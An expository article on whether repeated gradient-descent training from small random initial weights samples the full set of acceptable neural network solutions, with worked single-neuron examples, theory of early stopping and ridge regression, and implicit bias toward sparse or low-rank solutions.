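# Sampling solutions with gradient descent from small initial weights, and whether the sample covers all acceptable models

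## What it means to sample the acceptable models

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Each unit, or neuron, multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and passes on the result, usually after a simple nonlinear step. Training searches for weights that let the network perform a task, such as labelling an image or holding a signal in memory. For most networks and tasks, many weight settings work, often infinitely many. Researchers who want to know what the working settings have in common, or how much they differ, commonly train the same network many times, each time from new small random weights, and treat the results as a sample of all the settings that work. Whether this is justified depends first on what counts as working, and then on which of the working settings training tends to find.

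### One equation with infinitely many solutions

The smallest useful example is a single neuron with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and the output y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its only requirement is to output 1 when both inputs are 1, so its weights are acceptable exactly when w₁ + w₂ = 1. The acceptable pairs, such as (½, ½), (0, 1) and (−3, 4), form a straight line in the plane of possible weights. One equation cannot determine two unknowns, and a large network's task likewise cannot determine its weights whenever the network has more weights than the task has requirements.

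Gradient descent trains the neuron by reducing the error, here (w₁ + w₂ − 1)², which measures how badly a given pair of weights does. At each step, it computes the slope of the error with respect to each weight, then moves each weight slightly downhill. In this example both slopes equal 2(w₁ + w₂ − 1), so every step changes the two weights by the same amount.

Suppose the random initial weights are 0.02 and −0.01 and the step size is 0.1. The error starts at 0.98. The first step adds 0.198 to each weight and reduces the error to 0.35. If training stops once the error is at most 0.01, it ends after five steps in total, at about (0.48, 0.45). From the larger initial weights (2, −2), the same procedure ends near (2.46, −1.54). Both results are acceptable, and the initial weights determined which one training reached. The theory of single layers describes this dependence exactly.

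Qian and Pehlevan (2025) used the same method on larger networks in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*. They trained recurrent networks, whose neurons feed signals back to one another. They drew each initial connection among the N neurons from a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation g/√N, where g is the initial scale.

### The acceptable set

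In practice a model counts as working when its error is small enough. The largest error that still counts is the tolerance, ε. Very large weights may be implausible, for instance in a brain, so an analysis may also set a weight bound, W, on the length of the weight vector. The acceptable set contains every weight setting w of a given network that respects both limits:

A = { w : error(w) ≤ ε and ‖w‖ ≤ W }

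For the single equation above, the set of acceptable models is a narrow strip around the line w₁ + w₂ = 1, cut off by a circle of radius W. The set also depends on the architecture, meaning how the neurons are arranged and connected and what nonlinear step each one applies.

Changing any of these ingredients can change the kind of set that results as well as its size. *Geometric framework to predict structure from function in neural networks* (Biswas and Fitzgerald, 2020) adds a second requirement to the same neuron: when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the output must be 0. If the neuron is linear, this forces w₁ = w₂, and (½, ½) is the only solution. If the neuron instead outputs zero whenever its summed input is negative, the second requirement is met whenever w₁ ≤ w₂. There are then infinitely many solutions, which form a half-line that starts at (½, ½) and passes through (0, 1).

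The weight bound W determines how much of that half-line is acceptable. If W is below 1/√2 (about 0.71), there are no solutions. If W is between 1/√2 and 1, every solution has a positive w₁, so a neuroscientist could conclude that the first input must excite the neuron. If W exceeds 1, some solutions have a zero or negative w₁, and that conclusion no longer holds.

Raising the tolerance thickens the set of acceptable models, and at certain values it also adds new regions. For example, when error is measured as the total squared error over the two requirements, a neuron that responds in neither case has an error of exactly 1. A tolerance just under 1 excludes it, while a tolerance of 1 admits a whole wedge of weights for which the neuron never responds. Biswas and Fitzgerald call such jumps topological transitions. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) proves, for a class of classification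 problems, that with enough data and a small enough tolerance, the average acceptable model has almost as much error as the tolerance allows. In that setting, a model trained to the lowest achievable error differs from most of the set in at least this respect.

Neuroscientists usually call the set the solution space, while in machine learning it is commonly called the Rashomon set. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) recount in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* that the statistician Leo Breiman took the word from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four characters give entirely different accounts of the same crimes. The definitions differ slightly. *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) uses an absolute error limit, as above, so the set can be empty if the limit is too strict. Semenova and colleagues instead accept any model whose error is within a margin of the best model's error, and they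 define the set over functions, whereas the formula above defines it over weights.

According to *Partial Order in Chaos*, computing the full set of acceptable models exactly is intractable except for linear models with squared error, though the zero-error solutions for Biswas and Fitzgerald's threshold neurons also have an explicit description. Researchers therefore work with an ensemble, a finite collection of models from repeated searches. Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato (2026), in *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning*, report that the most common method is to retrain from different random initial weights, discard the runs that miss the performance limits, and continue until enough models remain. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, call such a collection an empirical Rashomon set and state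 that it contains only models that their training procedures can reach. Semenova and colleagues use the same term for the full set as computed from the training data.

### Coverage and proportions

In the earlier example of w₁ + w₂ = 1, with a weight bound of 2 and almost no tolerance, the acceptable set is a segment on which w₁ runs from about −0.82 to 1.82. It contains three kinds of solution: both weights positive, only w₁ negative, or only w₂ negative. Coverage is the extent to which an ensemble reaches every region or kind of model in the acceptable set. An ensemble of 1,000 models that all have positive weights has poor coverage because it misses the other two kinds. An ensemble with 900 models of the first kind and 50 of each of the others includes all three, but its proportions may still be wrong.

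The acceptable set contains the models that pass but doesn't assign them frequencies, so judging the ensemble's proportions requires a reference distribution, a stated way of weighting the set. If equal lengths of the segment get equal probability, then 38% of solutions have two positive weights and the ensemble's 90% is far too high. Someone who cares more about small weights could choose a distribution under which 90% is correct. Semenova and colleagues measure the size of a Rashomon set as a volume weighted by a prior distribution that the user supplies.

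A uniform distribution over the solutions still depends on the choice of coordinates. If both weights are restricted to be non-negative, w₁ lies between 0 and 1, and a uniform distribution along the segment puts w₁ below 0.01 in 1% of solutions. The same neuron can be written with w₁ = u² and w₂ = v², where u and v are the adjustable numbers. The solutions then form a quarter circle, u² + v² = 1, and a uniform distribution along that arc puts w₁ below 0.01 in 6.4% of solutions. Both descriptions allow the same input-output functions, but a nearly absent first connection is about six times as common in the second.

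Some measurements depend only on which models the sample includes. Apicella and colleagues compute ambiguity, the fraction of test cases on which at least two models in the ensemble disagree. If the rule for accepting models stays fixed, adding models cannot lower this number, so an ensemble gives a lower bound for the full set. Other measurements also depend on how often each kind of model appears. *Diverse and flexible behavioral strategies arise in recurrent neural networks* (Wierda, Dora and colleagues, 2025) treats networks with different random initial weights as different individuals and compares their variability in accuracy, bias and speed with that of mice. The natural reference distribution for this comparison is a population of animals, and the definition of the acceptable set does not specify that distribution.

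The number of models in an ensemble is a poor guide to how much they differ or whether they cover all the acceptable models. Apicella and colleagues trained pools of 100 models and counted how many came within the tolerance of the best. On tabular data, varying only the initial weights usually left fewer models within the tolerance than varying only the order of the training data, but those models often disagreed more. They chose 100 because resampling showed that the estimated share of passing models had become fairly stable by that size. That stability describes only the models the training procedure produces, so it can't show whether the procedure misses other acceptable models.

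### Different weights, same function

Coverage also depends on whether one compares weights or functions. The weight pairs (½, ½) and (0, 1) give the same output on the training input, x₁ = x₂ = 1. On the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 they give ½ and 0, so they compute different functions that satisfy the same requirement. In networks with hidden neurons, which lie between input and output, different weights can instead compute the same function on every input.

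*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the ways to change a network's weights without changing its output. One can swap two hidden neurons along with all their connections. If a neuron passes positive sums unchanged and outputs zero for negative ones, one can double its incoming weights and halve its outgoing ones. If it applies the S-shaped function tanh, one can flip the signs of both sets of weights. Swaps alone give a network with layers of n₁, n₂, … hidden neurons at least n₁! × n₂! × … equivalent arrangements (*Interfaces and Modules*, 2026), which is 3,628,800 for a single layer of ten.

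An ensemble could reach only a tiny part of weight space and still include every function that solves the task. Its members could also have different weights but all compute the same function. Sampling weight space uniformly doesn't sample functions uniformly, because some functions occupy more of that space than others.

Models can also differ in their internal activity, even when they compute the same function. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) used gradient descent from random starts to train networks on XOR, the task of reporting whether exactly one of two inputs is on. With two hidden neurons, they obtained six distinct networks in two families that computed different functions. In larger networks, they held the function exactly fixed and still found networks whose patterns of internal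 similarity were nearly uncorrelated.

Solutions can become more alike at one level while becoming less alike at another. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained 3,400 networks, with 50 random starts per condition, and compared their weights after reordering the neurons to match as closely as possible. On harder tasks, the networks' activity over time became more alike while their weights moved further apart. The comparison doesn't correct for the sign flips that tanh neurons allow, so part of the measured distance may be between networks that compute the same function. A claim about coverage therefore has to specify whether it concerns weights, behaviour or internal activity.

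### Why researchers train ensembles

In neuroscience, an ensemble is a source of hypotheses. Qian and Pehlevan describe the aim as producing several competing accounts of how a brain circuit might work, which experimenters can compare with recordings. If the ensemble misses a type of solution, nobody tests that hypothesis. Qian and Pehlevan trained 40 networks, ten at each of four initial weight scales, to add up one of two noisy signals and ignore the other. All 40 found the same type of solution, although they could produce a different type by penalising similarity to it. *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (2026) raises the related question of why biology settled on one solution when many fit the task.

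A second use is to measure how much equally good models disagree. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,500 medical image classifiers, 50 for each combination of dataset and architecture. In their main experiments, all but two models were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from the best in their group. Yet the share of cases whose diagnosis depended on the choice of model ranged from 1.2% to 50% across combinations. The models started from the same pretrained network and differed only in the random initial weights of the last layer, so the full set of acceptable models may well contain more disagreement than the researchers found.

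The most demanding use of a sample of models is to find what all acceptable models share. Biswas and Fitzgerald predict a connection between two neurons only when it appears, with the same sign, in every network that generates the observed responses. Such a prediction does not depend on which solution an animal has. But it is a claim about every acceptable model, so one sampled model that lacks the connection disproves it, while finding the connection in every sampled model does not prove it, because the sample may have missed some acceptable models.

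One counterexample refutes a claim that every acceptable model has some property. For example, the claim "every solution of w₁ + w₂ = 1 with length at most 2 has two positive weights" is false because (−0.2, 1.2) solves the equation and has length 1.22. A counterexample can come from any method, as long as it has the stated architecture and stays within the tolerance and the weight bound. A thousand training runs from small random weights would not have produced one here, because they all end near (½, ½), where both weights are positive.

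In a similar case from research on decision-making, Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, studied a task in which rats judge a series of sounds by location or by pitch, depending on context. A network can discount the irrelevant feature in three ways. Two change the signal that enters the network and the third changes its internal dynamics, and each solution is some mixture of the three. Pagan and colleagues trained 1,000 networks from random initial weights, and the solutions clustered near the one that relies only on internal dynamics. Earlier researchers had also found that solution in trained networks and proposed it as the leading candidate for the brain's mechanism. Pagan and colleagues then used the mathematics of the task to build working networks with any chosen mixture. They warn that trained networks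 "need not comprise the full set of solutions".

If no model in an ensemble contradicts a claim, the claim may hold for all acceptable models, or there may be exceptions in a region that training never reaches. Agreement in a random sample can support a statistical bound on how common exceptions are, but only under the distribution that produced the sample. Proving the claim requires an argument about the whole set of acceptable models. In Biswas and Fitzgerald's example, w₁ + w₂ = 1 and w₁ ≤ w₂ imply w₂ ≥ ½, so the second input excites the neuron in every solution, however large the weights.

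## Theory for a single layer: where training starts, stops and ends

For a single layer of weights trained on squared error, the initial weights, the data and the stopping time exactly determine where a run ends, so one can calculate what an ensemble will contain without training any models.

### Gradient flow for least squares

Take a linear neuron with N weights, written as a vector w, and P training examples. Example μ has the input vector x_μ and the required output y_μ. The error is the sum of the squared misses:

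E(w) = Σ_μ (w·x_μ − y_μ)²

Theorists often let the steps of gradient descent become infinitely small, which turns them into a smooth path called gradient flow. Apart from a factor of 2 that only rescales time, the path obeys

dw/dt = Σ_μ (y_μ − w·x_μ) x_μ

Ordinary gradient descent stays close to this path if its steps are small enough. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) bounds the gap.

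Each term on the right is an input vector multiplied by the amount by which the neuron's output still falls short, so training only adds multiples of the inputs to the weights. A direction at right angles to every input is unconstrained, because moving the weights along it changes no training output. The error has no slope in that direction, so the weights keep their initial component along it throughout training.

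The rest of the weight vector converges to a fixed target. If the examples can be fitted exactly, just one exact solution consists entirely of multiples of the inputs. Every other solution equals this one plus something at right angles to it, which adds length, so it is also the shortest, or minimum-norm, solution. This gives the end point of training:

final weights = minimum-norm solution + unconstrained part of the initial weights

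*Neural Network Approximation* (2020) describes the second term as the component not "seen" by the data. For the equation w₁ + w₂ = 1, the minimum-norm solution is (½, ½) and the unconstrained direction is (1, −1). The initial weights (2, −2) lie entirely along that direction, so the formula gives an end point of (2.5, −1.5). The run in the previous section ended slightly short of this point, at (2.46, −1.54), because training stopped at an error of 0.01.

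### What the ensemble inherits

The minimum-norm solution is the same in every run, so all the differences among fully trained models come from their initial weights. If each initial weight is drawn from a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ (the initial scale), the final weights also have standard deviation σ along each unconstrained direction. Training for longer or with a smaller step size doesn't change this.

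In *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, Advani and Saxe (2017) call these directions the frozen subspace. When the number of independent examples P is less than the number of weights N, frozen directions make up a fraction 1 − P/N of all directions. A neuron with 1,000 weights trained on 200 independent examples has 800 of them. At σ = 0.01, the part of its weight vector in these directions has a length of about 0.28 before and after training.

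If the weight bound allows the unconstrained part to have length up to 1, nearly every run ends in a very small fraction of the acceptable set. These runs end inside a ball of radius 0.31, which in 800 dimensions has less than one part in 10⁴⁰⁰ of the volume of a ball of radius 1.

Whether this makes the ensemble a bad sample depends on the reference distribution. *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection* (Lyle, Schut and colleagues, 2020) describes a result by Matthews and colleagues for linear models with noiseless data and more weights than examples. If the distribution of initial weights is treated as a prior belief about the right weights, training to convergence gives exact samples from the posterior, the updated belief after seeing the data. An ensemble of linear neurons therefore has exactly the right proportions if the reference distribution is a bell curve of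 width σ restricted to the solutions. But researchers usually choose σ to make training work well, and seldom because they believe the weights in the brain, or in any other system, have that size. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) explains that the samples are no longer exact, even for infinitely wide networks, once standard training adjusts every layer.

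There is a good reason to start small when the aim is prediction. Advani and Saxe trained a linear "student" on noisy examples from a linear "teacher" with random weights. With fewer examples than weights and little noise, the student's error on new inputs is approximately

(σ² + σ_T²)(1 − P/N) + noise variance

where σ_T is the typical size of the teacher's weights. The student's initial weights in the frozen subspace act as permanent noise, so a smaller σ gives better predictions. It also gives a narrower ensemble, for the same reason. Someone who picks the initial scale by test accuracy is thus picking it against coverage.

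### A neuron with a threshold

The neuron with output max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) shows what a threshold changes. As before, it must output 1 for the input (1, 1) and 0 for the input (1, −1). Its summed inputs in the two cases are

a = w₁ + w₂ and b = w₁ − w₂

and the exact solutions are a = 1, b ≤ 0. In the terms that Biswas and Fitzgerald use for such neurons in general, a is constrained, because the data fix its value, and b is semi-constrained, because the data limit it on one side only.

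The two input vectors are at right angles, so a and b evolve separately:

da/dt = 2(1 − a) if a > 0, and 0 otherwise

db/dt = −2b if b > 0, and 0 otherwise

If a starts positive, training brings it to 1. If a starts at or below zero, the neuron outputs zero for (1, 1), and a small change in a doesn't alter that. The gradient is therefore zero, and the run never learns the response. Since a is as likely to start negative as positive, half of all runs fail this way at every initial scale, and a researcher would discard them.

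A positive b makes the neuron respond to (1, −1) when it should not, and training shrinks b towards 0. A negative b already meets the requirement, so training leaves it unchanged. Every successful run therefore ends at a = 1 with b equal to its initial value or to 0, whichever is lower.

In terms of the original weights, w₁ = (1 + b)/2, so w₁ is negative only if b starts below −1. If the initial weights are independent with standard deviation σ, the initial b has standard deviation σ√2. At σ = 0.1, b would have to start seven standard deviations below zero, which happens in fewer than one run in 10¹². The probability is about 8% at σ = 0.5 and about 24% at σ = 1. Discarding the failed runs doesn't change these probabilities, because a and b start independent.

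With a weight bound of W = 2, b can go down to −√7 ≈ −2.65, because the squared length of the weights is (a² + b²)/2. The exact solutions form a segment from b = −2.65 to b = 0, and w₁ is negative on 62% of its length. An ensemble from σ = 0.1 would miss that whole part, so w₁ would wrongly look as certain to be positive as w₂.

A larger initial scale helps only up to a point. The table gives the share of successful runs that end with a negative w₁, before and after discarding models longer than the bound.

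| Initial scale σ | No weight bound | W = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | below 10⁻¹² | below 10⁻¹² |
| 0.2 | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 8% |
| 1 | 24% | 22% |
| 1.5 | 32% | 24% |
| 5 | 44% | 14% |
| Equal weight per unit length | – | 62% |

At σ = 0.2, a thousand successful runs have only about an 18% chance of including one or more with negative w₁. At σ = 0.5, they would include about 80, so the ensemble reaches both kinds of solution. But with the bound in place, no choice of σ raises the share with negative w₁ above about 24%. Half of the successful runs start with a positive b, and all of those end at the single point (½, ½). Making σ very large doesn't reduce the fraction of successful runs that end there, because most runs that start with a negative b then end outside the bound.

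Because of the pile, the Bayesian result for linear neurons also no longer holds. At σ = 0.5, restricting the initial bell curve to the solutions b ≤ 0 would put 16% of the probability on negative w₁, twice as much as training does.

In this example every successful run ends at the exact solution nearest to its starting point. *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss* (Vardi and Shamir, 2020) proves that this always happens for a single neuron whose output strictly increases with its summed input, if training reaches zero error. If the neuron has a threshold, training can end at a solution that is not the nearest. The paper's counterexample is a neuron with three weights and the inputs (3, −1, 0), (4, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 1), with required outputs 16, 18 and 0. The shortest solution is (5, −1, 0), and lowering its third weight gives other solutions.

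Starting from zero, training first raises the second weight, which makes the neuron respond to (0, 1, 1). To suppress that response, training pushes the third weight below zero. Later the second weight turns negative and the response disappears, but nothing pushes the third weight back, so it stays at about −0.04. If the last input is (0, 5, 5) instead, it stays at about −0.21. The end point thus depends on which requirements were active during training. Vardi and Shamir prove that no fixed score of the weights, computed without the data, can identify the solution such a neuron reaches. They also prove that a run that starts from zero and reaches zero error ends with a weight vector at most twice as long as the shortest solution. This dependence on the path therefore doesn't carry runs from near zero to the far end of a long semi-constrained direction.

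### Stopping at the tolerance

*Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (2025) notes that much of the theory of implicit bias concerns the limit that training approaches. Ensembles often contain models whose training stopped earlier, when their error first fell below the tolerance.

In this example, training of the threshold neuron stops when the error, measured as the square root of the total squared error, falls to 0.1. When b ≤ 0, the error is the distance of a from 1, so every a from 0.9 to 1.1 is acceptable. Runs from small weights start with a near zero, so they approach 1 from below and stop at a = 0.9. A small positive b hardly changes this. For example, a run that starts at a = b = 0.1 ends at a = 0.901 and b = 0.011. At σ = 0.1, fewer than one run in 10¹⁴ starts with a above 1.1 and so approaches 1 from above. Judging from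 the ensemble, every acceptable neuron would seem to respond too weakly to (1, 1), although half of the acceptable range lies above the target. Biswas and Fitzgerald saw the same kind of shortfall in recurrent networks they trained from small weights.

The shortfall is much worse in directions that the data constrain only weakly. For a linear neuron, one can choose perpendicular directions in weight space that learn independently. If z is the component of the weights along one of them and z* its target, then

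z(t) = z* + (z(0) − z*) e^(−st)

The strength s is the sum of the squared components of the training inputs along that direction. (In matrix terms, it is an eigenvalue of XᵀX, where the rows of X are the inputs.) The gap closes at rate s, so the frozen directions are those with s = 0.

The effect appears if the neuron is linear and its second requirement is replaced with a weaker one, that the input (0.1, −0.1) must give the output 0.1. The exact solution is now a = 1 and b = 1, or w = (1, 0). The strength is 2 along a but only 0.02 along b. Starting from zero, training reaches the tolerance of 0.1 at about t = 1.8. By then it has covered 97% of the distance in a but only 4% in b, and the weights are about (0.50, 0.47). The fit is acceptable because at a = 1 the tolerance allows any b between 0 and 2, but training has stopped near the lower end of that range. Bringing b within 1% of its target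 would take until t = 230, more than a hundred times as long. When training stops this early, a weakly constrained direction behaves almost like an unconstrained one, and the ensemble's spread along it is mostly the initial spread.

### The link to ridge regression

Stopping early resembles ridge regression, which minimises E(w) + λ‖w‖², where λ sets the strength of the penalty on long weight vectors. Both methods shrink the minimum-norm solution towards zero, most strongly in the weak directions. Ridge regression multiplies the component along a direction of strength s by s/(s + λ), while gradient flow started from zero and stopped at time t multiplies it by 1 − e^(−st).

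No choice of λ makes the two factors equal for every s, but Ali and colleagues show that λ = 1/t brings them close. For the neuron with the faint requirement, stopping at t = 1.8 corresponds to λ = 0.55. Ridge then keeps 78% of the target in a, the strong direction, where early stopping keeps 97%. In b, the weak direction, ridge keeps 3.5% and early stopping keeps 3.6%.

An exact match requires a penalty that varies by direction. Ali and colleagues prove that the weights at time t minimise the error plus a quadratic penalty whose strength along each direction is

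s / (e^(st) − 1)

The penalty is close to 1/t for weak directions and soon becomes negligible for strong ones. It depends on the data and fades as training goes on. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) uses it as a well-understood test case for a method that estimates such hidden penalties from trained models.

This similarity explains why early stopping is good for prediction. Ali and colleagues show that when λ = 1/t, the expected squared distance between the learned and true weights is at most 1.69 times as large for early stopping as for ridge. In one of Advani and Saxe's settings, the prediction error at the best stopping time was within 3% of the error with the best ridge penalty. However, *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (2025) shows that ridge can be nearly statistically efficient in cases where early stopping cannot,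 even when both are tuned as well as possible.

The formulas above for early stopping and a ridge penalty match only for runs that start at zero. From a random start, early stopping leaves the unconstrained part of the weights unchanged, while a ridge penalty pulls it to zero. According to *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), gradient descent with a small penalty converges from any starting point to within a distance proportional to λ of the minimum-norm solution, so an ensemble of linear neurons trained this way is one model repeated many times. With a small penalty, every successful run of the threshold neuron also ends near a single point, (½, ½), even at σ = 5.

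The collapse is gradual because the penalty shrinks unconstrained weights at a rate λ. With λ = 0.01, they still have 37% of their initial size at t = 100, so a short run may keep most of its spread. *Minnorm training* (2018) presents an algorithm designed to remove the weights' components along the frozen directions, and reports that it makes test error independent of the initial scale. This helps prediction but removes the variation that an ensemble is meant to show.

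### Which bias longer training removes

Small initial weights and early stopping distort the ensemble in different directions. In the threshold neuron, starting with small weights keeps b near 0, although values down to −2.65 are acceptable. Stopping at the tolerance keeps a at 0.9, although values up to 1.1 are acceptable. Training longer removes the bias from stopping by moving a to 1, but it does not change a negative b, so the bias from the small initial weights remains.

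At an initial scale of σ = 1, many runs start with a above 1.1, and training lowers a to the edge of the acceptable range. Among successful runs with b ≤ 0, about 48% end at a = 0.9, 44% end at a = 1.1, and the remaining 9% start inside the acceptable range and need no change in a. The ensemble is no longer one-sided, but most of it is still at the two edges.

Training until the error is zero also fails to sample the whole range of acceptable models. Every successful run then has a = 1, so the ensemble doesn't cover the range from 0.9 to 1.1. Someone who set the tolerance at 0.1 because measurements are noisy would want that range represented. Exact solutions are also unusual among acceptable models when there are many constrained directions, as in the classification problems described earlier. In 100 dimensions, more than 99% of a ball's volume lies in the outer 5% of its radius, so most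 acceptable models have errors close to the tolerance. Stopping at the tolerance therefore gives models with a typical amount of error, but runs from small weights still have their errors on the side nearest the starting point.

A researcher can check for the stopping bias by training the same runs for longer. If a property disappears, as the weak response to (1, 1) does here, it came from stopping early. A property that remains may hold for every solution, or it may come from the initial weights. At σ = 0.1, a positive w₁ remains however long training continues, as does w₂ ≥ ½ at zero error.

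## Theory for multi-layer networks: why small initial weights favour simple solutions

In a single linear layer, the scale of the initial weights sets how widely trained models spread around the minimum-norm solution. In a network with two or more layers, it also affects which solution they spread around. Small initial weights lead to solutions that use few neurons or few inputs, even when the acceptable set contains many others.

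### Growth from near zero

The smallest two-layer network multiplies its input by one weight, u, and the result by another, v. If the input is 1 and the required output is s, gradient flow on the squared error gives, apart from a constant factor,

du/dt = (s − uv) v and dv/dt = (s − uv) u

Each layer's gradient is proportional to the other layer's weight, so two weights near zero hardly move at first, however large the error is. If they start equal and positive, they grow exponentially at the rate s until their product approaches s. A single weight trained to reach s obeys dw/dt = s − w, so if it starts near zero, it moves fastest at the beginning.

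Exponential growth turns a moderate difference in the usefulness of two directions into a large difference in the size of their weights. Suppose a network can reduce its error along two directions, the first is twice as strongly related to the required outputs as the second, and all weights start at 0.0001. When the weights along the first direction reach 1, those along the second have only reached 0.01. If all weights start at 10⁻⁸, those along the second have only reached 0.0001. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, derive the general rule for two-layer linear networks with small random initial weights of scale σ. If the stronger direction has strength s₁ and the weaker has strength s₂, the weights along the weaker one are of order σ^(1 − s₂/s₁) when those along the stronger one reach order 1.

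In some architectures, units rather than directions grow at different rates. When a unit's output depends on the square of its incoming weights, as in a simplified attention head, a typical growth law is dv/dt = v². If two units start at 0.01 and 0.008, the second is only at about 0.04 when the first reaches 1. The random initial weights therefore determine which unit grows large first.

Either way, training proceeds in steps. The error stays on a plateau, drops quickly and settles on another plateau. At each plateau the weights pass near a saddle point, where the slope is zero but some directions still lead downhill. Zhang and colleagues show that at these points the network computes a function that a narrower network could compute, and that each step adds one or a few effective units. If the error on a plateau is within the tolerance, a run that stops there returns a simpler model than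 longer training would.

A linear network learns without intermediate steps when the strengths are equal, because all directions then grow together. Networks of tanh neurons also start by growing along one direction, but Zhang and colleagues expect that they do not generally go on to learn in steps. For deeper networks, the theory covers less of the training run. In *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026) study how the weights of deep networks of threshold neurons move away from zero. Along the best escape direction, the strongest component of the ℓ-th layer's weight matrix is at least ℓ^(1/4) times as large as any other, which means at least twice as large at the sixteenth layer. What happens after this first escape is less certain. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes stepwise learning throughout training in deeper networks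 as an open problem.

### Diagonal linear networks

The effect of scale has an exact formula in a network where each input has its own path to the output. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, write each weight of a linear neuron as a difference of squares,

w_i = u_i² − v_i²

and train the numbers u_i and v_i. The neuron can compute exactly the same functions as before. All the u_i and v_i start at the same value σ, so the initial output is zero. If gradient flow on the squared error reaches an exact solution, that solution is the one with the smallest value of

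Q(w) = σ² Σ_i q(w_i/σ²), where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z arcsinh(z/2)

When σ is large, q(z) is close to z²/4, and training finds the solution with the smallest L2 norm, the ordinary length used so far. As σ goes to zero, Q becomes proportional to the L1 norm, the sum of the weights' absolute values. Minimising the L1 norm tends to set many weights to exactly zero.

With a single requirement, the proof gives the final weights as w_i = 2σ² sinh(x_i ν), where x_i is the i-th input and ν is the number that makes the output correct. The table applies this formula to two requirements separately. In both cases, (1, 0) is the solution with the smallest L1 norm, so w₂ should approach zero as the initial scale σ shrinks.

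| Initial scale σ | Final w₂ if 2w₁ + w₂ = 2 | Final w₂ if 1.1w₁ + w₂ = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.097 | 0.42 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.32 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 0.08 |
| Limit of zero | 0 | 0 |

In the second case the two inputs are almost equally useful, so the first weight outgrows the second slowly, and even at a scale of one millionth the solution is some way from the limit. Woodworth and colleagues prove that approximating the L1 norm for all weight vectors at once can require an exponentially small scale. They suggest that experiments in the limit may be infeasible, because training also takes longer to leave zero from a smaller scale. In deeper models, where w_i is a difference of cubes or higher powers, a polynomially small scale is enough.

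An ensemble needs random starts, so each input i can be given its own random starting value, shared by u_i and v_i. These values affect the solution when their scale is large. In the limit of small scale they have no effect, and every run for the requirement 2w₁ + w₂ = 2 ends at (1, 0). A linear layer started near zero also reaches the same solution on every run, but that solution is (0.8, 0.4), which uses both inputs.

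Shrinking only one layer's initial weights does not produce the same limit. *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021) studies a version in which each path has separate first-layer and second-layer weights, and the sum of their squares controls the transition. A path that starts with weights 1 and 0.0001 has a tiny initial output, but this sum is about 1, so training behaves as it would from fairly large weights.

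Small initial weights can improve prediction while narrowing the ensemble, as in a single layer. Woodworth and colleagues note that if only r of d inputs matter, the L1 solution needs on the order of r log d examples to predict well, while the L2 solution needs on the order of d.

### Matrix factorisation and the dispute over norms

Matrix completion is the task of filling in the missing entries of a table from the known ones. A two-layer linear network can do this by representing the table as a product of two matrices, UVᵀ, and training both on the known entries. The rank of a matrix is its number of independent rows, so in a matrix of rank 1 every row is a multiple of the same row.

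*Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (2017) gave the first account of what small initial weights do here. It conjectured that with small enough steps and initial weights close enough to zero, training finds the solution with the smallest nuclear norm. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which are the strengths of its independent directions, so it is the matrix counterpart of the L1 norm.

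*Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2019) tested the conjecture by varying how many matrix entries were known. When many entries are known, the solution with the smallest nuclear norm also has the lowest rank, so experiments can't show which of the two properties gradient descent favours. With fewer known entries, the two solutions can differ, and the results in those cases suggested that gradient descent favours low rank.

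A two-by-two matrix shows how the accounts can disagree. Suppose the two off-diagonal entries must be 1, the bottom-right entry must be 0, and the top-left entry, x, is missing. The nuclear norm of an exact solution is √(x² + 4), which is smallest at x = 0. That solution has two equal singular values, so its rank is 2. No exact solution has rank 1, but if the bottom-right entry may be 0.01 instead of 0, setting x = 100 gives a matrix of rank 1. If that entry may be only 0.0001, rank 1 requires x = 10,000. In this example, lowering the rank therefore increases the norm.

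*Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) proves that for certain completion problems, with probability at least one half over the random start, every norm grows towards infinity as the fit improves, while the rank essentially falls towards its minimum. In the two-by-two example, the determinant is x times the bottom-right entry minus the product of the other two. Gradient flow preserves its sign if the two layers start balanced, meaning that their weights match in size and direction. If the determinant starts positive, x must grow to keep it positive as the off-diagonal entries approach 1 and the bottom-right entry approaches 0. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (2020) reports that the theory for balanced starts closely matches ordinary gradient descent with small steps from near zero.

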